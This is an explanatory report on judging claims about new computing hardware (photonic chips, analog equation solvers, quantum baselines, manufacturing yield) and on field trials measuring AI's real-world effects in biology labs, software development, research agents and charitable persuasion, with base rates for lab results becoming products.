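Even an infinitely fast component would make this job only five times faster. Raising the component's share of the work from 80% to 95% would help far more, making the job about 17 times faster. The formula also works for energy, where p is the share of the job's energy previously used by the part the component now handles.

Memory often accounts for much of the remainder. The developers of Albireo, a design for a processor that computes with light, left out the energy needed to fetch data from DRAM, the memory chips outside the processor. *Architecture-Level Modeling of Photonic Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Andrulis, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) included it. With optimistic assumptions about future optical parts, DRAM took 75% of the system's energy, so even a processor that used no energy would have saved only a quarter. But the designers could reduce the energy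 spent on memory by handling inputs in batches and keeping intermediate results on the chip, which cut the system's total by two thirds.

Analog processors, which represent numbers as voltages or brightness instead of digits, also need converters at their inputs and outputs. In the standard model used in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning et al., 2026), a converter's power doubles with each extra bit of precision, so going from 8 bits to 16 multiplies it by 256. The penalty for added precision is much smaller in digital chips. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained neural networks, slowed to a quarter of its 8-bit speed when it worked with 16-bit numbers.

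The TPU also shows how much the host computer matters. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives figures with and without the host server's power. The TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as an Intel server processor of the same period when the host's power was left out, and 17 to 34 times as much when it was included. Only the second range reflects the electricity bill, which includes the host's power.

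A usable comparison therefore has to match or include:

1. The task, completed to the same accuracy.
2. The numerical precision.
3. The baseline: a current chip with well-written software.
4. Memory and data conversion.
5. Lasers or cooling, where the device needs them.
6. The host computer.

Many published figures fail on several of these. According to *A case study on the performance metrics of integrated photonic computing*, by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, most work on photonic computing (computing with light) has gone into the optical parts rather than into integrating them with the surrounding electronics.

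A prototype's speed figure may apply only to a narrow task. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes a Lightelligence chip that solves one kind of optimisation problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best systems based on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. It handles lists of 64 ones and zeros. That could be valuable to someone with many small problems of this kind, but it is almost no help in estimating the cost of running a language model.

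### Lightmatter's photonic processor

The California company Lightmatter described a more general photonic processor in Nature in April 2025. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying a list of inputs by a large table of numbers, called weights, and adding up the results. In Lightmatter's chip, the inputs travel as light. Photodetectors turn the light into electric currents, an adjustable circuit scales each current by a weight, and the currents are added together. A converter then turns the total into a digital number.

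This arrangement could save energy because multiplications increase faster than conversions as the array gets larger. A 128 × 128 array does 16,384 multiplications in one step but has only 128 inputs and 128 outputs to convert, so it needs one conversion for every 64 multiplications. A 512 × 512 array, which Lightmatter's team thinks would fit on one chip, would need one for every 256.

The calculation assumes that the weights stay the same from step to step. In attention, the part of a modern language model that relates words to each other, they change because both sets of numbers being multiplied are newly calculated. Zhu and colleagues note that one older family of optical chips would need new settings for every multiplication, and that calculating them for even a 12 × 12 table takes an ordinary processor about 1.5 milliseconds. Lightmatter avoids that delay by setting the weights electronically.

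Lightmatter built a complete photonic processor, with six chips in one package, including four optical arrays of 128 × 128. It has about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. In *A New Kind of Computer*, the company's founder, Nick Harris, reports that the processor ran an image classifier, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. The team didn't retrain or modify these models, and their accuracy was close to that of 32-bit digital hardware. Earlier photonic chips had run only simplified tests.

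The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Its four 128 × 128 arrays contain 65,536 multipliers, which would deliver exactly that rate if each did a billion operations per second without pause. The figure is therefore almost certainly a peak rate and should be compared with other peak rates. The table compares it with Nvidia's published GPU specifications.

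| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second | Power | Trillions of operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU (2015) | 23 trillion | 40 W | 0.6 |
| Lightmatter's processor (2025) | 65.5 trillion | 79.6 W | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 700 W | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 trillion | 1,000 W | 2.3 |

On these figures, the photonic processor is a little more efficient than a digital chip from 2015 and about a third as efficient as the B200. The comparison is rough, partly because the four chips use different 16-bit number formats. In Lightmatter's format, a whole block of numbers shares one scale factor, which makes the analog arithmetic easier. In addition, Nvidia's wattages are maximum ratings for packages that include memory.

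Counting the host processors' power would widen the efficiency gap. Lightmatter's servers hold up to eight photonic processors and two Intel processors. If each Intel chip draws 200 watts, that adds 50 watts per photonic processor in a full server and lowers its efficiency from 0.8 to about 0.5. The same 50 watts would lower the H100's efficiency by only 7%, because each H100 already draws much more power.

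Critics can also overstate the gap. The website Live in the Future lists the H100 at 2.9 to 5.7 trillion operations per second per watt without giving the precision. Those numbers match Nvidia's 8-bit specifications, and the higher one counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Comparing them with Lightmatter's 16-bit figure makes the H100 look about 3.5 to 7 times as efficient, while a like-for-like comparison gives 1.7 times.

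Lightmatter's case for the future rests largely on lower numerical precision. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to as few as 4 bits, and the energy photonic computing uses falls very fast as precision falls. In the standard model, going from 8 bits to 4 cuts a converter's power by a factor of 16, while a GPU typically runs about twice as fast. Several wavelengths of light could also share the same hardware. A commentary in Nature, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Photonic chips developed to improve computing speed and reduce power consumption* (2025), suggested that demonstrations like this one could finally allow engineers to build more powerful and efficient systems with light.

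Simulation offers some support for that. Zhu and colleagues modelled three photonic designs, including their converters, lasers and memory, and found one more energy-efficient than the B200. But the result is for a simulated chip at 8 bits, and members of the team had created both that design and the simulator. In their model, the other two designs, which researchers have studied for longer, lost much of their advantage once the surrounding electronics were counted.

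Lightmatter has shown that a photonic processor can run ordinary neural networks accurately. It hasn't yet shown that the processor saves energy, and Harris concedes that moving data would limit overall efficiency even if the arithmetic used almost no energy.

### Peking University's equation solver

Zuo, Wang and colleagues at Peking University (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, describe a way to solve equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known table of numbers, b is a known list and x is the list to find. They report that it could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors.

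Each cell in a resistive memory array stores a number as a conductance, which measures how easily the cell passes current. When voltages are applied to the array, the current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up along each line. The array thus multiplies a table of conductances by a list of voltages in one step. To solve an equation Ax = b, the circuit uses amplifiers to feed the array's output back into it until the voltages settle at the solution x.

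The first circuit's answer is crude, with an average error of about 19%, or 2.4 bits of precision, in one test. A second set of arrays, which holds an accurate copy of A, then calculates how far the answer misses b, and the first circuit solves for a correction. Repeating this cycle improves the answer. In one example each cycle added about three bits, and after nine cycles the answer was accurate to 24 bits, comparable with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

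That solves a real problem, since low precision has long held analog computing back. The speed claim is mostly a projection:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 24-bit solution of a 16 × 16 problem | Measured, by splitting the problem into 4 × 4 blocks |
| About 120 nanoseconds for one rough 4 × 4 solution | Measured, with faster amplifiers than the board normally used |
| About 10 times the throughput and 3 to 5 times the energy efficiency on a 128 × 128 problem | Projected from measured speeds, assuming 32 × 32 arrays; the largest solving array in the experiments was 8 × 8 |
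| Up to 1,000 times the throughput and nearly 100 times the energy efficiency | Projected, assuming still larger arrays and faster circuits |

A personal computer controlled the solving circuit, which was built on a circuit board with separate amplifiers and converters. Its amplifiers had about a thirtieth of the bandwidth of those in the speed test. If the settling time scales as the group's theory predicts, a rough solution on the normal board took nearly four microseconds.

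The correcting step can take much longer than the rough solutions. Three cycles on a 4 × 4 problem with 12-bit numbers required 288 low-precision multiplications. At the measured 60 nanoseconds each, running them one after another would take 17 microseconds, compared with 0.36 microseconds for the three rough solutions. Many of the multiplications can run at the same time on separate arrays, but a fast device would need to include those arrays and their converters.

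The baseline is also easy to misread. Zuo and colleagues compare their throughput with that of one H100 core. An H100 has nearly 17,000 cores, so 1,000 times the throughput of one core is about 6% of the whole chip's. Comparing with one core is defensible because the solver is small and a finished chip could contain many copies of it, but the result doesn't show that the device is 1,000 times faster than an Nvidia GPU.

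The choice of core does not affect the energy comparison. An H100 performs about 0.1 trillion 32-bit operations per second per watt at peak, so the nearer projection corresponds to about 0.3 to 0.5 trillion and the best case to almost 10 trillion. Both projections count the operations a digital chip would have needed and include an allowance for converters, but they come from a model of the finished device.

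The strongest case for the solver is in mobile-phone base stations, which must separate many users' overlapping signals by solving moderately sized equations very quickly. In tests with simulated radio channels, the solver matched 32-bit digital accuracy within three cycles for a station with 128 antennas serving eight users. Arrays of 32 × 32 would be useful there. Engineers have already put a similar feedback circuit on a single chip, with 64 × 64 arrays of conventional memory, so integration is a realistic near-term goal. Converters take up most of the projected chip area, but the review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) argues that careful design can limit their overhead.

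AI is a weaker case for a fast equation solver, because neural networks mostly multiply matrices and seldom solve matrix equations. If solving equations took 5% of the time in some training method, even an infinitely fast solver would cut the training time by only 5%.

### A baseline that moved

Google's 2019 quantum result illustrates the risk of comparing a measured time for a new machine with an estimated time for an existing one. Sycamore, a chip with 53 working quantum bits, took 200 seconds to produce a million samples from a random quantum circuit. Google estimated that Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same task.

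| Year | Classical comparison | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google's estimate for Summit | 10,000 years |
| 2019 | IBM's estimate for Summit, using its disk storage as well as its memory | 2.5 days |
| 2021 | Actual run by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences on 512 GPUs | About 15 hours |
| 2024 | Actual run by Zhao and others on 1,432 GPUs | About seven times faster than Sycamore |

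Sycamore's reported performance still stands, but Google's estimate of how long a classical computer would take to do the same task was wrong by a factor of more than a million, mainly because Google had assumed a poor classical method. Google did predict in its 2019 paper that classical simulations would come to require less computation, and that larger quantum chips would continue to outperform them.

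Google's claims now rest on those larger chips. In December 2024 it reported that Willow, with 105 quantum bits, had completed a harder version of the test in under five minutes, and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10²⁵ years. In October 2025 it reported a physics calculation that ran 13,000 times faster on Willow than it would with the best known classical method, and said another quantum computer could check the answer. No one had refuted either comparison by the end of 2025, but both again use an estimate of the classical running time.

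Sampling random circuits has almost no practical use, so even a permanent quantum lead at it would not change a forecast of computing power for AI. Another Willow result is more relevant to useful quantum computers. When Google enlarged the group of physical quantum bits that together protect one unit of information, the error rate roughly halved at each step. Earlier machines had tended to make more errors as they grew.

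Baselines improve in ordinary computing too. A chip that is twice as efficient as today's GPUs has no efficiency advantage if GPUs double in efficiency before it ships.

### From one working device to thousands

Engineers describe progress towards mass production with manufacturing readiness levels, a ten-step companion to the TRL scale. At level 4 the developers can make the device in a laboratory, at level 8 a pilot production line works, and at level 10 a factory produces at full rate. A device can perform very well in a Nature paper and still be at level 4.

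Much depends on yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a chip, then:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Each of Lightmatter's optical arrays measures 14 × 24.96 millimetres, or about 3.5 square centimetres. Lightmatter's actual defect rates are not in its announcement, so these two cases are hypothetical:

- At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, typical of a mature process, the yield is exp(−0.35), or about 70%.
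- At 0.5 per square centimetre, it is exp(−1.75), or about 17%.

The processor needs four of these arrays. If the company packaged them untested, all four would work in about 25% of packages in the first case and in fewer than 0.1% in the second. Manufacturers therefore test chips before assembly, but an assembly fault can still waste six good chips.

The formula underestimates the share of working chips when a design includes spare parts, as in memory chips that can replace a bad row with a good one. For analog devices, the estimate is too high because a component can drift slightly out of range and cause a failure without any visible defect. Lightmatter has to stabilise about a million photonic components with dedicated circuits. If each component had a one-in-a-million chance of being uncorrectable, and the chip had no spares, only 37% of processors would work.

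The Peking group reports that all 400 memory cells it tested could hold the eight levels it needed. By the formula for clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean about eight bad cells in a 32 × 32 array. The true rate may be far lower. Still, some of the same researchers describe manufacturability and yield as limits on the size of such arrays in *BlockAMC* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced their method of splitting a large problem among small arrays. Both groups have the advantage that their chips come from commercial silicon processes and don't need a new kind of factory.

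Software can stop a product even if the hardware can be manufactured. Lightmatter's earlier photonic processor, Mars, announced in 2020, failed because its software and structure were too rigid, according to SemiAnalysis' *Beyond Advanced Packaging*. The newer processor accepts programs written in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual tools for AI, which removes one obstacle. A buyer would still want to know how many common operations run without hand-tuning, and whether the maker can secure enough foundry capacity, packaging and memory to fill an order.

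### A new design on a proven process

Google built its first TPU without new physics, using ordinary digital transistors on a 28-nanometre process that was already several years old when the chip went into service in 2015. In 2013 Google had calculated that it would need to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It then designed, tested, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months.

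The engineers kept the risk low. They put the chip on a card that plugged into existing servers, had the host send it instructions, and left out features that would have taken longer to build, including zero-skipping and many power-saving features. The software had to accept programs written for other processors. Google was also its own customer, so it knew what work the chip would do.

The TPU had a peak speed of 92 trillion operations per second, but it averaged 21.4 trillion, or 23% of that peak, across six of Google's applications. The fastest application reached 86 trillion and the slowest 2.8 trillion. Four of the six spent much of their time waiting for memory.

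Google's chip reached only 23% of its peak speed, but it was still about 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and GPUs that Google was using at the time, and Google installed it widely. A new chip should be judged by its speed on the buyer's own work compared with the alternative, and it can be the faster option even when it falls far short of its peak.

The choice of test also mattered. The application that reached 86 trillion was a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. Jouppi and colleagues found that all nine papers on neural-network chips at a leading conference in 2016 looked at convolutional networks, though these networks made up about 5% of the work in Google's data centres. Albireo's throughput also depended on the test, falling well below the published figure when Andrulis and colleagues modelled it on a network with other kinds of layers.

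A working sample of a photonic or resistive-memory chip doesn't show whether thousands of copies would perform consistently. This is less of a concern for a chip like the TPU, which is made with an established manufacturing process, so a working sample resolves most of the technical uncertainty.

### Optical links before optical processors

Optical links have carried data between computers for decades and are standard in large data centres, but optical processors are only beginning to reach customers. The German company Q.ANT, for example, delivered one to a supercomputing centre near Munich in 2025.

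Lightmatter's history follows the same order, although the company started with the processor. Lightwave's *Lightmatter unveils Passage wafer-scale, programmable photonic interconnect fabric* records that the company announced the processor first and its optical link, Passage, a month later. TechInsights' *Lightmatter Connects Chiplets Optically* reports that the company had found that connections between processors were limiting its computing work. By the end of 2025 it was showing four racks of production hardware for links, according to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*. The product menu on Lightmatter's website lists links, light sources and evaluation kits but no processor, and Harris writes that connecting millions of chips is the problem to solve today.

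Optical links are easier to build than analog optical processors because a receiver only has to tell bright from dark, and it can correct the occasional error. An analog processor has to distinguish hundreds of levels of brightness or current, and small errors add up across thousands of multiplications. Photonics researchers expected light to be useful in computing, and they were therefore proved right sooner about moving data than about arithmetic. A forecaster who dismissed the field because optical processors were slow to arrive would have failed to predict the success of optical links.

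### When to add a device to a compute forecast

A compute forecast estimates how much useful calculation will be available by a given date. A new device belongs in it once there is evidence of these things:

1. People outside the company have run complete, current AI models on it.
2. They measured sustained speed and power at the wall socket, with memory and the host included.
3. The device beat the best available alternative on cost or energy for that work.
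4. The maker has reported yields from repeated production runs, or has delivered enough units to make a low yield unlikely.
5. Customers have ordered it in known quantities, and the maker has secured the factory capacity to deliver.

The first three and a firm order may be enough for a new digital design on an established process, but evidence of repeated production is essential for a device based on new physics. A device that fails this test may still matter eventually, and a long-range forecast can include it in a separate scenario with its own probability.

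How much a device adds to total computing power also depends on how many are made. Ten thousand of Lightmatter's 2025 processors would have the same peak 16-bit throughput as about 660 H100s, which is negligible compared with the millions of AI chips in the world. Optical links could have a larger effect without doing any arithmetic. If they raised the average use of existing chips from 40% of peak to 50%, available computing power would rise by a quarter.

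## Testing whether laboratory performance carries over to ordinary use

A company can test a new chip on its own workload before ordering thousands. The nearest equivalent for an AI system that people have to work with is a field trial, in which ordinary users bring their own tasks, including ones that don't suit the system. Researchers measure an outcome that somebody values, such as a finished product or money raised. A comparison group shows how much people would have achieved without the system.

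Ideally, a study assigns the system to people at random. When people choose for themselves, skilled and enthusiastic workers often adopt a new tool first, and the results of their skill are attributed to the tool. Few studies have all of these features, so it helps to note which ones a study lacks.

### Choosing the outcome

A gain from a new tool usually has to carry through several stages before it is useful to anyone. For example, an AI tool may help a programmer write more code, but only some of that code is released, and only some releases attract users. Early outcomes are easy to count, but gains in them can disappear at later stages. The later outcomes matter more, but because they are rarer and depend on many things besides the tool, a small trial may fail to detect a change in them. A sensible plan is to choose one late outcome in advance, make the trial large enough to detect a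 worthwhile change in it, and record the earlier stages to see where any gain disappears.

Time saved can also exaggerate the benefit of AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value they created with AI, because speed and value can differ if people change what they work on. In one of its examples, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard quickly. The time saving is large if the dashboard would have taken days by hand, but the researcher might never have thought the dashboard worth days of work.

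### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models have outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge, which raised the worry that chatbots could help untrained people make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first spent four hours learning to use chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks, with goals but no protocols. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

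The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with chatbots (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%) completed all three.

This null result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. With one more success in the chatbot group and one fewer in the other, the chatbot group would have had the higher success rate.

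A null result is informative only if the trial had enough power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% for the comparison group and 27% for the chatbot group. The second prediction was clearly too high, since it implied that about 21 novices in the chatbot group would finish, and only four did. But the predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, is inside the confidence interval, so the main result can't show whether the forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help.

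The researchers combined all five tasks in the study, including a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA, in one statistical model. They estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with a chatbot, but anything from 15% to 52% would fit the interval. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

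The intermediate steps also point to a modest benefit. The chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 steps. In cell culture, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant when the researchers counted only people with good attendance, but excluding people after random assignment can make the groups unequal.

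The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the chatbots more did not do better at cell culture.

The trial therefore does not rule out a real benefit from the models of mid-2025, and it did not test those of 2026. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, and they note that newer biology systems make fewer errors in sequence analysis. The results could also overstate what novices can do outside the trial, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real novice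 would have to obtain.

### From faster coding to software that people use

In software, research groups have measured different stages between writing code and finding users. METR first measured how long tasks take. In the first half of 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The result also surprised the researchers, according to Fortune.

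A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten returning developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR distrusts these figures because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

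A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose AI halves the time for four out of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, saving 20% of the time overall. If a developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 7%. METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

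*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. The company had reached the target by April 2026, but each change received much less human review.

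| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Typical size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output could have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If adopters went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the others went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect would be 1.5 divided by 1.2, which is 1.25, or a 25% increase. Their main estimate is that AI use had multiplied output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the doubling reflects a company-wide trend, which AI may have partly caused.

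The records rule out some simpler explanations. Pull requests got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, although some of the fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code. Each developer's gain began when they started using AI, not when the company announced its target.

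The data cannot be used to separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience. When He and colleagues tested for a jump in output in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found one as large as those after real releases. Developers were also not randomly assigned to use AI, so enthusiastic ones may have changed their habits at the same time. He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In older code, the gain was about 12%, too small to distinguish from zero.

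Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the company coped mainly by passing reviews to AI. Developers later reversed roughly the same share of changes as before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that figure would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody fully understands.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with records of their AI use. Coding activity, counted in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. More apps also reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

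Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to human work that AI speeds up less. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a standard formula for two inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

output = (w × C⁻³ + (1 − w) × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

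Here C is the amount of coding and H the amount of other human work, each relative to its old level, and w is the weight given to coding. As a simplified example, suppose coding rises to 2.8 times its old level and the human work stays the same. Setting w to 0.57 reproduces the 30% increase in releases. With that weight, even unlimited coding would raise output by only 33%. But if coding stayed at 2.8 times its old level and people got through 50% more of the other work, output would rise by 87%. A forecaster who assumes the human work will stay as slow as it is now could therefore be badly wrong, and the company that automated its reviews was already speeding that work up.

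Part of the drop between commits and releases may have other causes. An AI agent may save its work in smaller pieces than a person would, which raises the number of commits without adding code, and some new projects may not have reached a release yet. App use may also be flat because new apps compete for the same limited hours of attention. Flat use doesn't show that the extra software is worthless, since a company's internal tools never appear in an app store.

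### Research papers that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could take over a whole research project. The study gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

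The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The organisers intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' research judgement was much weaker than their engineering. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

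Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Of the eleven who answered a question about engineering, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Someone who correctly predicted the rejections could still have been quite wrong about the agents' abilities.

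Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. There was also no comparison group of people who tackled the same questions in six days, whose papers might also have been rejected. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so the cause was probably not specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

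An agent with these strengths and weaknesses can still be useful to a researcher who chooses the direction and leaves the engineering to it. Many organisations already use agents in a similarly limited way. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, the first systematic study of agents in production found that most run for only a handful of steps before a person intervenes. Agents can therefore be widely used even if they fail at open-ended projects, so widespread use is weak evidence that they can manage such projects.

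### Persuasion that raised real money

Some laboratory results carry over to behaviour that matters outside the laboratory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) first measured changes in opinion. Participants discussed a British policy issue by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI systems changed opinions more than any group of people did, beating elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale.

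People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, and earlier research had found that effects on opinions and on behaviour could be unrelated. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. A control group chatted about an unrelated subject.

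Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's increase was more than three times as large, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between them is more certain, at 14.7 pence with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

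The experiment had a comparison group, random assignment and real money, but it still differed considerably from ordinary fundraising. The participants were paid volunteers and all the conversations were typed, which suits an AI that can produce long, detailed messages in seconds. In an earlier experiment, when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it no longer outperformed debaters who had received extra coaching. The small bonus also makes it impossible to judge whether such fundraising would pay. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser cost about £23 and raised less than 7 pence.

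The effect also faded over time. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a typical gap of ten months. These results strongly support a forecast that AI will do well at one-off text appeals, but give much weaker support to a forecast that it will change people's beliefs lastingly.

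Cyber abilities that evaluators had seen in tests also appeared in real incidents in 2026.

### Extrapolating from a trial of an older model

Trials take months to run and publish, so the available results usually describe models that developers have since replaced. Within a year, for example, METR's 19% slowdown no longer described current AI. Multiplying an old effect by the improvement in a benchmark score doesn't give a reliable current estimate, because a benchmark covers only some of the stages that lead to the outcome.

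A better rule is to update the old result one stage at a time:

1. Start from the trial's whole interval, not only its central estimate.
2. Find out what stopped people at each stage.
3. Where the model's mistakes stopped them, raise the estimate if newer models do better on a test of that same skill.
4. Where something else stopped them, such as manual skill or a shortage of reviewers, leave the estimate alone unless that has changed too.
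5. Widen the range, because nobody has tested the new combination.

In the biology trial, wrong DNA sequences were one obstacle, and researchers can check on a computer whether newer models still produce them. A better chatbot may help less with handling cells, which is a separate obstacle. Suppose 20% of novices get through the DNA stage and half of those manage the manual work, so 10% finish. A model that doubled success at the DNA stage would raise the total to 20%, and one that got every novice through that stage would raise it to 50%.

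A newer model will usually do at least as well as the old one with the same users and tasks. But the version on sale may be less helpful than the one in the trial, because Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests.

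## How often and how fast laboratory results have become products

When a laboratory result is too new to have been tested in the field, a forecaster can start from how similar past results fared. This takes two base rates: the share of results that ever became products, and the time the successful ones took. If half of all results become products, and half of those take ten years or less, the chance of a product within ten years is 25%. A forecaster who ignored the failures would put it at 50%.

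### Why a list of successes can't give the share

A researcher who picks 20 well-known products and traces each back to its first laboratory demonstration will learn how long those successes took, but not how often demonstrations become products, because every case in the sample succeeded. Adding ten failures for comparison doesn't fix this, because the resulting success rate of two in three only reflects how many successes and failures the researcher picked.

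To measure the share of laboratory results that become products, a study has to select its cases by how they looked at the start and then follow all of them. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies*, a 2020 plan for medical research, describes two separate studies. One takes published laboratory work on promising therapies and records how far each therapy has progressed, which gives a rate. The other starts from therapies that succeeded and looks for what they had in common.

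Technologies can fail late in development, and a list of products leaves those failures out. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready* describes three technologies that reached level 6 of the readiness scale but were never used on a new aircraft: drag-reducing grooves called riblets, coatings that repel insects, and active control of airflow. They worked in tests but had problems with wear, operation and certification, which the readiness assessment had left out.

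### A hundred and one promising findings

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) searched six leading journals, including Science, Nature and Cell, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or a new way of preventing disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002, about 20 years later. This is the right way to choose cases, because selecting articles for their promise rather than their later success keeps the failures in the sample.

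| Stage reached by October 2002 | Findings | Share of all 101 | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published with a clear promise | 101 | 100% | |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Used extensively | 1 | 1% | 20% |

Most of the losses came before the first randomised trial. Most findings that reached a trial had at least one favourable result, but only about a quarter of those with a favourable result went on to be licensed. The 5% is uncertain, since five successes in 101 give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

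Some findings might have succeeded after 2002, but probably not many. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later.

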